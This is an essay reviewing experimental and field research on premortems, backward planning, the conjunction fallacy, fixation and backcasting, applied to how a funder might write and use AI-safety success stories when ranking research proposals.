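Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed (the premortem group) lost about twice as much confidence as students who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The cons-only group is the most useful comparison because those students also focused on the plan's faults. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, but that rise was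 justified only if the solutions were good.

In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott added a group that imagined success. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department that warned of a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords or lose network access. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that this plan would succeed. One group then imagined that the plan had completely failed and gave reasons, a second imagined that it had completely succeeded and gave reasons (the experimenters call this a "promortem"), and a third did an unrelated task. Then everyone rated the plan again.

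Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024, d = 0.81, a large effect). Students who had thought about why the plan worked were no more doubtful than students given the unrelated task. With fewer than twenty students per group on average, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of imagining success. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in groups.

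Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, worked with far more people, 2,345 in all, over three preregistered studies and a pilot:

| Task | People | Paid according to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting basketball playoffs | 937 | Yes |
| Predicting fantasy football | 708 | Yes |
| Reaching a personal health goal | 615 | No |
| Solving anagrams (pilot) | 85 | Yes |

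After people made a prediction or set a goal, some imagined that it had turned out badly and others that it had turned out well. Depending on the study, the rest imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone who did an exercise gave at least two reasons for the outcome. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. Part of that difference may be because imagining success raised confidence slightly. Keysor and colleagues' experiment was too small to rule this out.

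Lower confidence is good for people who start out overconfident, like the funder who forgot about inspectors and overestimated the story's chances tenfold. But nobody carried out the lockdown plan or the password plan, so we can't tell whether the students' confidence ended up closer to the truth. A premortem on an excellent plan might make people doubt it for no good reason.

### More reasons and better reasons

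Whether a premortem gives people more reasons a plan could fail depends on the method they would otherwise have used. In one experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method based on the worst case. Both methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. In another experiment, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, alone or in groups, and gave more reasons with the premortem. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. The premortem may add most when people don't know the plan well, but two experiments are not enough to tell.

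The best evidence about quality comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Gallop, Willy and Bischoff turned into an article in 2016. The participants were 101 experienced program managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes for a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

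A panel of senior faculty then scored the work without knowing which technique had produced it. They rated each risk separately for creativity and plausibility, and a risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. They rated changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and recommended better changes.

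The scenario came from a real case in which the original planners had missed some serious risks. The panel checked which teams found those risks, and the premortem teams did better. This is much closer to a test of correctness than anything in the 1989 study, because some of the right answers were known from the real case.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only 17 to 25 teams, or around ten per technique. Also, if the premortem teams followed Klein's steps, they wrote down their reasons alone before anyone spoke, which people often don't do when they brainstorm. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis showing that people produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm in groups than when they do it individually. Some of the advantage could therefore have come from writing silently for ten minutes rather than from imagining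 failure. A funder can do both by following the procedure, but testing whether imagining failure works better than imagining success would require an experiment in which both groups write in silence.

Gandhi and colleagues found that people who imagined failing blamed it more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. Those reasons may be accurate for a basketball prediction, but they don't much help someone with a health goal. A premortem on an AI plan could easily produce only causes like "the other countries refused to sign" and "Congress did nothing", which wouldn't show the team what to do differently. The leader could ask everyone for at least one cause that the team could have prevented, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test this.

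### What premortems miss

The largest field record is *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), which represents companies that run sites for the US Department of Energy. The 39 premortems EFCOG collected from the Savannah River nuclear site had identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. An average session took three hours.

For projects that went on to draw up a full risk register, EFCOG traced where the entries came from. Premortems had supplied 313 of the 425 risks, or 74%. Teams found the other 112 later, when they went through the project one activity at a time, from design and permits to construction and startup. EFCOG treats the 74% as evidence that premortems work very well, but the premortem came first and so had the first chance to find the obvious risks. Another method used first might have done just as well.

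The premortems missed the other 26% of the risks, and the share of serious risks was roughly the same among those missed as among those caught. EFCOG suggests that the teams may have known more by the time of the later review, or that the review worked because it was more focused and used lists of topics. If the second explanation is right, people need a list of all the steps as well as an exercise in imagining failure, which supports naming every step in a success story. EFCOG does not report how many of the risks happened.

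In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two premortems that their team of six ran while designing a device for libraries to lend to people who had hardly used a computer, so that they could get help from a tutor by video. One premortem covered the tutoring session and the other covered borrowing and returning the device. The two took about an hour and a half in total. The team listed 30 failures and 33 solutions, and 15 of the solutions were new to everyone on the team.

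One imagined failure was that a librarian might make the device sound difficult. The team realized that it had worked only with library staff who were already enthusiastic about its tutoring program, and that it also had to design for staff who weren't. AI success stories can have the same problem when the people writing them talk mostly to people at AI companies who already care about safety. But Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem may not find every way a plan could fail, and they recommend adding more deliberate methods where failure would be very dangerous.

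### Better results

Listing more risks doesn't affect a plan unless someone acts on them. Gandhi and colleagues gave people a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. People who had imagined failure were less confident, but they were no more likely to take that chance.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, saw something similar in real projects. Ten teams, with 68 members in total, did premortems early in a year of work on a computer game. On average they found 17.8 reasons why the game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons were about complexity, such as having too many levels, but few teams made their game simpler, even though they had named the problem themselves and written down remedies for it. The study apparently had no comparison group, so the teams might have cut even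 less without the exercise.

The clearest case of better results comes from a field course. *Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which 48 army cadets at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges. (A later write-up of what seems to be the same experiment gives the number as 52.) Each team used a short version of the premortem for half the challenges and its normal way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the cadets made better plans and fewer errors, without taking more time overall. They also fixated less while solving problems, which probably means they gave up sooner on approaches that weren't working. Every team used both methods, so the result can't be due to one method having better teams.

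The cadets had a reason to act on what they found, since they had to carry out the plan a few minutes later and the mistakes would be their own. Most decisions about AI research are more like a game developer's decision to cut levels, which gives up something the team wanted in order to avoid a problem that may never occur.

Success-oriented exercises can improve results too. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team spends five to seven minutes on five questions. The team describes what it expects, pictures the results it wants, names what could help and what could get in the way, and makes a plan of action. In the experiment, 119 teams of three tried to solve a fictional murder through 20 puzzles. Teams that did the preview solved an average of 9.20 puzzles, compared with 8.03 for teams that did not (d = 0.39, p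 = 0.037).

This finding modestly supports starting from the desired result, but the preview includes a question about obstacles, so the experiment didn't test imagining success alone. The other teams had no discussion, so perhaps any seven minutes of planning would have helped. The experimenters also excluded three teams whose notes on the preview were missing or inadequate. Teams in the other group didn't have to write notes, so the exclusions may have removed a few careless teams from the preview group only, which could matter with a p-value of 0.037. Schollaert and colleagues contrast their method with the premortem but did not include a premortem group.

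### A success story with no failure exercise

Together, these experiments suggest that someone who writes only a success story will probably stay about as confident as before or become slightly more confident.

Gandhi and colleagues' finding about blame suggests a second problem. If people who imagine failure tend to point to outside causes, people who imagine success will probably credit their own efforts. An AI company writing a success story may then describe its own research in detail but cover governments or rival companies in one sentence, and gaps in those parts of the story would be the hardest to notice. This is speculative, because the people in those studies were explaining their own performance, not the future of a whole field.

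None of this shows that the story should be complete before the premortem. In Klein's procedure, the team only needs to have heard a plan, and EFCOG recommends doing the exercise early, before people are committed and start to take any mention of a risk as criticism of someone. That fits a rough story followed by a premortem better than strength (a), the demand for a full story before any ranking. But a plan that stops at "and then a treaty" gives people little to criticize. None of these experiments varied the amount of detail in the plan, so they don't show how much a premortem needs.

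A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could take a historical plan that failed because its authors forgot a step, as Gallop used the torpedo, and give it to three sets of teams. One set would explain how the plan succeeded, another would explain how it failed, and the third would do both, spending half the time on each. Everyone would write alone first. The experimenters would then count how many teams found the missing step and how many different remedies they proposed.

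Planners can also take failure too seriously. Miller and Rosenblum warn that some participants may use a premortem to water down a strategy, or prolong the exercise in a futile effort to remove every risk, and that a plan with very little risk may achieve very little. They also worry about leaks, so in government they have run premortems in a trusted group without a written record. Keeping premortems secret is awkward for people like Hobbhahn, who want AI companies to publish their plans so that others can criticize them. A company could publish the plan and keep its premortem private, but outsiders would then have to find the weaknesses themselves.

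### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon, and many of the participants were students with no stake in the plan. An AI success story covers years or decades, and some of its authors have built their careers around it. That commitment could make a premortem more useful or less. Klein claims that a premortem makes people overinvested in a project less reckless, a benefit that experiments on students with no stake can't show. But people with a lot invested may also be better at finding reasons to carry on, as most of the game developers did.

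Lack of knowledge is probably a bigger obstacle. In Klein's laptop example, one person knew about the problem and others already had the solution, and the exercise got them to say so. The engineers in Gallop's experiment could draw on experience of earlier projects, but nobody has experience of an AI transition. A premortem can bring out a doubt that a participant already has, such as whether inspectors could detect cheating, but it can't supply a fact about future AI systems that nobody knows. Schollaert and colleagues say they don't know how far, if at all, people can simulate extremely uncertain situations.

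People who run premortems on long plans for uncertain conditions outside AI speak well of the method. Miller, who led an outside group that reviewed US military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007, reports that the group learned something new from a premortem in every one of a couple of dozen reviews. This is encouraging, but it comes from people who like the method, and no second group reviewed the same strategies in another way for comparison.

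For a funder with ten proposals, the evidence is good enough to justify spending an afternoon on the exercise. The funder should decide beforehand who has the authority to change the plan, since the game developers wrote long lists but made few changes. If the plan will run for ten years, the funder can repeat the exercise every year as more becomes known, and stop if the lists no longer affect which projects get money.

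## Experiments on backward planning, detailed scenarios and fixation

None of the premortem experiments tested whether planning in reverse helps. Other psychologists have tested this, mostly with students who had essays to write or exams to pass. There is more research on how detailed stories affect the people who write or read them, and its results are less encouraging for anyone who wants a complete story.

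### Later predictions

People usually expect to finish projects sooner than they do, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes a classroom survey in which students said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than expected. This happens partly because people picture each step of a plan running smoothly, leave out interruptions and other demands on their time, and base their prediction on that picture. Someone writing an AI success story could easily do the same.

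In four experiments reported in *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) randomly assigned people to plan backward from the end, forward from the present, or without instructions about direction. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

| Task | People | Backward | Forward | No direction given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for a date (imagined) | 232 | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
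| Writing a 12-page paper (imagined) | 136 | 2.25 days | 3.44 days | 3.79 days |
| Students' own projects | 147 | 2.77 days | 3.87 days | 4.03 days |
| Online workers' own projects | 187 | 2.57 days | 4.11 days | 3.33 days |

In the first experiment, it was 2 p.m. and the date was at 8. In the second, the paper was due in two weeks, and students would earn an extra 2% for every day it was early. The last two experiments used real projects that people hoped to finish as soon as possible, such as an essay, a slideshow for a wedding or a bathroom renovation. In all four experiments, backward planners predicted the latest finish, and the difference between them and the other two groups combined was statistically significant. They did not expect the work itself to take more hours. Wiese and colleagues think the backward planners allowed more time for outside delays.

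It is less clear that planning backward helps people find missing steps. In the date experiment, backward planners listed 12.9 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for forward planners and 11.4 for the third group, and they expected more obstacles. When planning the paper, they listed no more steps than the other groups, though they thought it would be harder to stick to the plan. For real projects, the groups didn't differ significantly in steps or obstacles. Backward planners reported more new insights in three of the four experiments, but they were rating for themselves how much the exercise had helped. Nobody checked whether the task needed the extra steps.

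Wiese and colleagues also pooled the results and found more steps, insights and obstacles. But their table gives nearly identical values for the fourth experiment as for the first, apparently by mistake, so the pooled figures are unreliable.

Anchoring could explain the later predictions more simply. Someone who plans backward starts by thinking about the deadline, which may pull the predicted finish towards it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people wrote a full plan between thinking about the deadline and making the prediction, and because planning backward sometimes changed what was in the plan. In their third experiment, however, backward planners predicted finishing about a day later than the others, but their plans had no more steps, and they reported no more insights or obstacles. This weakens the second reason, since planning backward may have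 made the predictions later without improving the plans.

### Were the predictions more accurate?

Only the fourth experiment measured when people actually finished. Two weeks after the first questionnaire, 125 of the 187 participants reported that they had completed their project. The table shows how many days before the deadline they had expected to finish and how many days before it they actually finished.

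| Planning direction | Predicted | Actual | Too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 days | 2.64 days | 0.18 days |
| Forward | 3.91 days | 1.98 days | 1.93 days |
| No direction given | 3.00 days | 1.79 days | 1.21 days |

The planning fallacy appeared again in the forward group and in the group without a direction, but backward planners' predictions were off by only about four hours on average. Wiese and colleagues conclude that planning backward removed the bias by leading people to predict later finish times, without changing when they finished.

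Compared with the other two groups combined, backward planners predicted finishing about two thirds of a day later and actually finished about three quarters of a day earlier. So roughly half of the improvement in accuracy came from finishing earlier. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, and we can't tell whether backward planning made people more realistic, got them to work sooner, or did both.

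Individual errors can also be large even when the average error is small. In the backward group, people were commonly wrong by two or three days in either direction. Across all the groups, people who predicted finishing a day earlier than others finished only about 0.3 days earlier. The comparison also leaves out people who had not finished, who were probably some of the most optimistic.

Everyone in these experiments wrote out the steps of the plan, but most were still too optimistic about when they would finish. So a story that is "complete" only in the weakest sense, that it names every step, can still have an unrealistic timeline. Earlier research on breaking tasks into parts gave mixed results. According to Wiese and colleagues, breaking tasks up seems to help less when the parts look easy or the task is far in the future, and asking for a detailed, concrete plan can even make people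 more optimistic.

No independent team appears to have repeated the four experiments. The planning fallacy is much better established, since researchers have found it in schoolwork, paid work and personal projects.

### Higher hopes

Wiese's backward planners became less optimistic about time, but *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) reports what looks like the opposite. Students who planned backward were more motivated, had higher expectations of reaching their goal and felt less time pressure.

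The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* reports that the five studies covered schoolwork, tests, comprehensive exams and job interviews. In one, students made a seven-day study plan, and those who planned backward completed more of it. In another, students planned for a real exam, and the backward planners scored higher even though both groups wanted similar grades. The advantage depended on the goal being complex. When students planned for a midterm, which was simpler than planning for a final exam, planning direction did not affect their motivation, and the backward planners felt more rushed.

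Two theses have since tested how far these benefits extend. In *Started from the future now we're here*, a thesis at Wilfrid Laurier University, Boulton (2019) asked students to describe a future they wanted for themselves, in either the short or the long term, and then to plan how to get there. Across three studies, Boulton found some evidence that planning backward increased motivation for short-term visions, but no evidence that it did for long-term ones. It did not make either kind of future feel closer. Boulton calls the findings "relatively inconsistent" and advises companies to be careful about promoting such exercises. The long-term visions, for which the thesis found no evidence of a benefit, are the closest thing in these experiments to a success story for AI.

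For *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Ünlü (2024) asked 104 people to put nineteen tasks in order for a company event either one month or six months away. Planning backward felt harder (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.4 for planning forward) and made no difference to motivation or to how clear the plan seemed. Ünlü concludes that planning backward reduces time pressure when the goal is distant, but the difference in time pressure between backward and forward planners was not quite significant at either distance. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Still, effects on motivation and clarity were central to the 2017 result, and neither replicated here.

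The two original findings could both be true. Suppose a student has an essay due in two weeks. After planning forward, she expects to finish four days early but is only 70% sure of finishing on time, because she isn't sure what she will do in the second week. After planning backward, she expects to finish two days early and is 85% sure of finishing on time. Her estimate is later because she has allowed for delays, and she is more hopeful because she knows what to do each day. Wiese and colleagues could not have seen a loss of hope in their third experiment anyway, because they excluded the 17 students who predicted they would miss their deadline.

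Higher hopes may be justified for an exam, because a motivated student studies more. A funder's enthusiasm does much less to bring about an AI treaty that other countries have to sign. If backcasting raises a funder's hopes as much as it raised those students' hopes, the extra hope is reasonable for steps that depend on the funder's own work and mostly unreasonable for the rest.

### Detail that makes a story less likely and more believable

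The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and P(B given A) is at most 1. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake of judging otherwise the conjunction fallacy.

Their participants included 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though relations are suspended in every future where both events happen. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it gave a reason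 for it.

An AI success story can have the same effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading countries sign a treaty on AI by 2040, and that a serious accident comes first in 30% of the futures where they sign. Then the story "an AI system shuts down hospitals across a continent, the public demands action, and the leading countries sign a treaty" has a probability of at most 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the author adds that a particular president brokers the deal, which would happen in half of those futures, the maximum falls to 3%. Yet each detail makes the story more convincing, because it helps explain why governments changed their minds and who persuaded them. A reader who would have given the treaty alone a 20% chance might give the full story 30%.

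This makes the ranking rule harder to use, because a funder who has just read a well-told story will probably overestimate some of the step probabilities. A more complete story is likely to make this problem worse.

But a success story is also a plan, and detail can make a plan better. If a funder adds "we pay for inspection tools" to the story and then pays for them, the chance of a treaty might rise from 0.2 to 0.25. The whole story is still less likely than the treaty alone, but the treaty is now more likely. Adding a president who brokers the deal doesn't have this effect unless someone intends to act on that detail. It makes sense for a funder reviewing a story to keep the details that give someone a job to do and to be suspicious of those that only make the ending feel natural.

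In the best-known version of the fallacy, participants read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist, then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. In 2021, Cheng, Fong and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 people and found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James. Their replication supports the basic phenomenon, but it did not include the forecasting experiment, which is the one most relevant to success stories.

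### Explaining a future and ignoring the others

Writing a success story means explaining how success comes about, and explaining how something could happen tends to make people think it more likely. Derek Koehler reviewed the experiments on this effect in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). In a typical experiment, people explain why a particular outcome might occur, such as one team winning an upcoming game, and then estimate how likely it is. They become more confident in the outcome they explained, even though the experimenter chose it and they learned nothing new.

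Koehler proposes that to explain an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. This affects how they see the problem, which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and some of the effect remains when they later judge whether the outcome will happen. If the funder spends a month explaining how AI companies come to share their safety research, the funder could therefore become more confident that they will, without learning anything new about the companies.

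Researchers have replicated a closely related effect. In the original experiments, people who learned how the first trial of a scientific study had turned out became too sure that later trials would give the same result. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists a successful 2021 replication on its page *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and a small to medium effect (d = 0.40). Those participants had heard about at least one real result, while someone writing a success story has only a hypothetical one, so the comparison is inexact.

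Writing a pessimistic story as well may not help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues tried this in 2000 with people's predictions about their own tasks. According to Wiese and colleagues' summary, participants came up with scenarios that differed from their original plans, but their predictions did not change. They could imagine things going badly but didn't treat those scenarios as relevant to when they would finish. One possible reason is that people who want to finish early find grounds for dismissing any sign that they won't. A funder who has put years into one approach has at least as strong a motive to dismiss bad scenarios as a student who wants to finish an essay early.

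This helps explain why a paragraph on risks at the end of a plan often has little effect on the rest of it. The planner has considered the risks and may believe that this was enough.

### Copying the example

Fixation is a different problem from the overconfidence discussed so far, because a funder could have accurate doubts about a story and still be unable to think of another one.

In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave design problems to engineering students and professional engineers. Participants who first saw a flawed example solution put more of its features, including the flaws, into their own designs than those who had not. One problem asked for a spill-proof coffee cup and ruled out straws and mouthpieces. The example had both, and people who had seen it were more likely to use them anyway.

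A success story could have a similar effect on research proposals. If a widely read story has AI companies inspecting one another's models, people may propose ways to improve these inspections, even though a company has a reason to be lenient with a rival that will inspect it next. Mutual inspection would then be a flaw copied from an example, like the straw in the coffee cup. The comparison is imperfect because a funder usually has more than an hour and can talk to critics. But a funder who wrote the story could find it harder to abandon than a drawing supplied by an experimenter.

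Plans can narrow attention in the same way. Ünlü describes research by Bayuk and colleagues (2010), who found that people with a concrete plan became worse at acting on opportunities outside the plan that served their goal.

Examples can also be useful. Ut Na Sio, Kenneth Kotovsky and Jonathan Cagan combined 43 design studies in *Fixation or Inspiration?* (2015). When people saw examples, they copied from them and explored fewer kinds of solution, but they explored those kinds in more depth and their ideas tended to be more novel. Examples helped most when they were few and unusual. Fixation has appeared in many studies besides the original one, but the evidence doesn't support the simple conclusion that examples are bad for creativity.

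This gives the funder a reason to be more careful with familiar stories than with strange ones. Most people in AI safety have already heard the story in which AI systems do the safety research, so reading a longer version is unlikely to give them a new idea. A story in which insurers refuse to cover data centers until their owners pass a safety inspection might be much less likely to come true and still lead to better proposals.

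The two effects also suit different stages of work. If a funder already knows that inspection is the gap, having ten engineers go deeply into one type of inspection may be good. The same focus is worse while the funder is still deciding what the gaps are, which is when meeting the completeness requirement takes the most detail.

### Tested remedies

Warning people is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications on anchors that people generate themselves. They found that anchoring was robust, but found no evidence that warning people about it beforehand made a difference. Those experiments were about numbers, not plans, but they make it doubtful that a note such as "this is only one possible future" will help readers much.

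Asking people to think about obstacles has improved their time predictions in some studies but not in others. A premortem lowers confidence but may not reduce fixation much, since people can list many ways for a plan to fail and then repair the same plan.

Basing estimates on similar past projects has a better record. Wiese and colleagues report that people made unbiased predictions when experimenters had them base their estimates on how long earlier tasks had taken, and that the same approach reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects. There are no past AI transitions, but some steps in a success story have plenty of precedents. For example, a funder can look up how long countries have taken to negotiate inspections under other treaties.

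Changing the question can make the conjunction fallacy much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. When students also estimated how many men were over 55, the share who made the mistake fell to 31%. When the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25%, and with both changes it fell to 11%. Researchers have since argued about whether counting removes the fallacy or only reduces it. Either way, a funder can easily ask, "Out of 100 futures, how many have a treaty? How many have an accident and then a treaty?"

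Explaining more than one outcome is the remedy most directly relevant to success stories. In three experiments reported in *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event, then judge how likely the possible outcomes were. Explaining one outcome biased people towards it. Explaining a second outcome reduced this bias only if that outcome was plausible, but it didn't need to be the opposite of the first.

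People who find it depressing to write about disaster could write a second success story instead, which might have some of the same benefits as a failure story. If AI companies solve the problem through research in the first story, governments could stop development for twenty years in the second. A story in which slightly different companies solve it through research probably wouldn't count as an alternative, and neither would one that the funder considers ridiculous. Three believable stories are likely to be more useful than ten if nobody takes the other seven seriously.

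Hirt and Markman's result seems to conflict with that of Newby-Clark and colleagues, whose participants also imagined alternatives but weren't influenced by them. The difference may be that Newby-Clark's participants were predicting their own work and wanted it to go well. If so, a funder who writes all the stories alone may take only the favorite seriously and write the others as an exercise. Wiese and colleagues mention evidence that people are more willing to consider obstacles when they imagine a task from an outside observer's perspective. A funder could go further and ask someone who prefers a different approach to write the second story.

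These experiments give fairly good reasons to write more than one success story. They provide less evidence on how rough the stories should be, since nobody seems to have compared one complete story with several rough ones. Detail can still help with a complex goal whose steps depend on one another, as it may have helped the students who planned for final exams.

It also matters which steps are detailed. A one-page story can include the step "countries verify the treaty" without showing that the inspectors are missing, and writing three such stories wouldn't show it either. The funder could outline each story from start to finish, then work out in detail only the steps that the ten proposals address and any that look suspiciously easy. This would take longer than writing three short stories, but the funder wouldn't have to decide details such as which president brokers the treaty.

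## What backcasting has achieved in energy, sustainability and AI workshops

Planners have used backcasting on real problems since the 1970s, first in energy and later in food, transport and land use. Unlike most experiments on planning backward, some of these projects ran for years and included companies and ministries that could act on the results. Their record should help show whether describing a desired future changes which research gets done, but hardly anyone has gone back to check.

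### An alternative to energy forecasts

Energy forecasters in the 1970s usually extended past trends, expected demand to grow rapidly, and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, proposed a "soft energy path" instead. He started from a future society that used much less energy and got it from renewable sources, then worked back to the present. According to *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026), people doing this kind of analysis also questioned whether energy use had to keep growing.

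John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, turned Lovins's principles into a method in 1982 and called it energy backcasting. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, gives the six steps of Robinson's 1990 version:

1. Determine the objectives.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets.
3. Describe the present system and the materials that flow through it.
4. Specify the outside factors that the study takes as given.
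5. Construct scenarios.
6. Analyze their impacts.

The central step in the 1982 version was to model the whole economy at the end of the period. The analyst then worked out how much energy that economy would need. Robinson wanted to know whether each scenario was physically, technologically and economically feasible, whether society could make it work, and what policies it would take. If a scenario heated every home with wood but the country's forests couldn't grow enough, the analyst would have to go back to step five and change the scenario.

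This requires a detailed end point, but Robinson said the purpose was not to produce blueprints. A study was meant to compare several futures so that policymakers could see what each would involve before choosing. A funder who followed Robinson would therefore do a lot of work before ranking any proposals and still not have a mainline.

Robinson laid out the steps without specifying who sets the goals, and at first only analysts took part. By 2003 Robinson was letting residents of a river basin in western Canada build future scenarios on a computer, judge how much they liked them, and try again.

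### When backcasting suits a problem

In 1996 the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg listed the conditions in which backcasting is most useful:

- the problem is complex and persistent;
- solving it takes a major change;
- dominant trends are part of the problem;
- it involves side effects that markets don't deal with;
- there is enough time to develop radically different alternatives.

The first four conditions describe the AI transition fairly well. For example, a company that releases a dangerous system doesn't pay for all the harm it causes, so the market won't make it careful enough. The fifth is doubtful. The Dutch government's main backcasting program looked forty to fifty years ahead, whereas Hobbhahn, writing in 2025, thought AI might replace top researchers by 2027. If time is that short, a success story has to rely mostly on things people can almost do already, and backcasting loses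 some of its advantage over forecasting.

Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, suggested in 2000 that planners forecast first and backcast only if present trends are unlikely to reach the goal. A funder could apply this test to each step of a success story. If AI companies will build cheaper monitoring tools anyway because the tools save them money, the step is necessary but the funder doesn't need to pay for it.

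### Fixing only the principles

In 2000, John Holmberg and Karl-Henrik Robèrt described a version of backcasting that requires much less detail about the end point. It comes from The Natural Step, a Swedish organization that helps companies become sustainable. A company first adopts principles that any acceptable future must satisfy, such as using fewer resources and protecting ecosystems. It then checks where its present activities break those principles, imagines futures in which its activities comply, and looks for strategies to reach them.

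Saglietti and colleagues explain why it helps to separate ends from means. "No carbon emissions from fossil fuels" is an end, and switching from oil to biofuels is one means to it. A trucking company can adopt the end today and decide later whether its trucks will run on biofuel or batteries. If it started from a full scenario with biofuel trucks, it might spend years looking for biofuel while batteries got cheaper.

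The dispute about the completeness requirement is similar. Katzke and Bullock's existential security is much closer to a principle than to a scenario, because it specifies what must be true of the future but very little about what the future looks like. A principle can also expose a gap without a story. For example, anyone who compares the principle "no country can secretly train a dangerous AI system" with the present will ask how other countries would know, which leads to the inspectors that the earlier four-step story left out.

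But the principle doesn't explain why a country would let the inspectors in, or what the country would want in return. Those questions come up only when somebody tries to write the steps. A principle can also be too broad to be useful. All ten of the funder's proposals would probably satisfy "AI should benefit everyone," so that principle wouldn't help the funder choose among them.

Quist reports that Ikea, the carpet maker Interface and Scandic hotels used the Natural Step version successfully. One of the accounts supporting this was written by Holmberg, who helped develop the method. Nobody seems to have tried the two versions in similar organizations and compared the results. The difference between them is also smaller than it sounds, because people using principles still imagine a future in the third step, though they can replace it more easily if they learn that it won't work.

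### Three Dutch projects up to ten years later

The Netherlands ran several dozen backcasting projects from the early 1990s. Other researchers had studied what participants learned shortly after a project ended, and one had looked at results three years later. Quist was the first to systematically follow up projects after five to ten years, and chose three. One was about replacing meat with protein from other sources, and another was about how households could eat more sustainably. The third was about using the same land for farming, nature, recreation and water management, with the Winterswijk region as a test case.

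| | Meat alternatives | Shared land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Budget | about €2 million | about €2 million | about €200,000 |
| Visions of the future | one | one | three |
| People who championed a vision | two | two | none |
| Largest follow-up | €5–10 million of development by companies | €5–10 million regional program | funding proposals, which failed |

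All three projects produced agendas that included research and development, so backcasting can generate research priorities. The first two agendas also attracted money. The meat project led to a €1.5 million research program, and companies developed and sold meat substitutes. Around Winterswijk, farmers tried using fields for several purposes, the regional plan took up some of the ideas, and other regions repeated the exercise. Nearly everything from the household project disappeared after its participants' applications for further funding failed. The groups broke up and the three visions faded.

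Even the two successful projects had produced only small niches by the time Quist studied them. The Ministry of Agriculture had stopped supporting meat alternatives, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. It is also hard to tell how much of the follow-up the projects caused. Quist counts a product from the dairy company Campina as follow-up to the meat project, but also lists Campina's entry into the market among the outside developments that helped.

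### Why two projects lasted

The household project had three visions and the others had one each, and Quist concludes that a single vision makes follow-up more likely. But the household project had a tenth of the money, no protection from senior people in government or business, and organizers who were more interested in developing the method than in carrying out the results. Any of these could explain why it failed, and Quist acknowledges that which factors mattered most can't be determined from the cases.

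If Quist is right about single visions, this is hard to reconcile with the earlier point that writing several stories reduces overconfidence. The planners in the land-use project started with four visions and then gave each one its own project with different participants. A funder could likewise write several stories while deciding what to support, but ask each team to work on only one.

The meat project's organizers first described a general future in which attractive alternatives replace much of the meat that people eat. Fewer participants supported a later, more specific version. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) give its target as replacing 40% of meat by 2040. In both successful projects, people kept the core of the vision for years but adjusted the rest to suit their own organizations. Losing support over details matters less to a funder who can act alone than to someone who needs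 companies and governments to agree. For example, a story that says which country hosts the inspectors could lose the support of every other country that wanted to host them.

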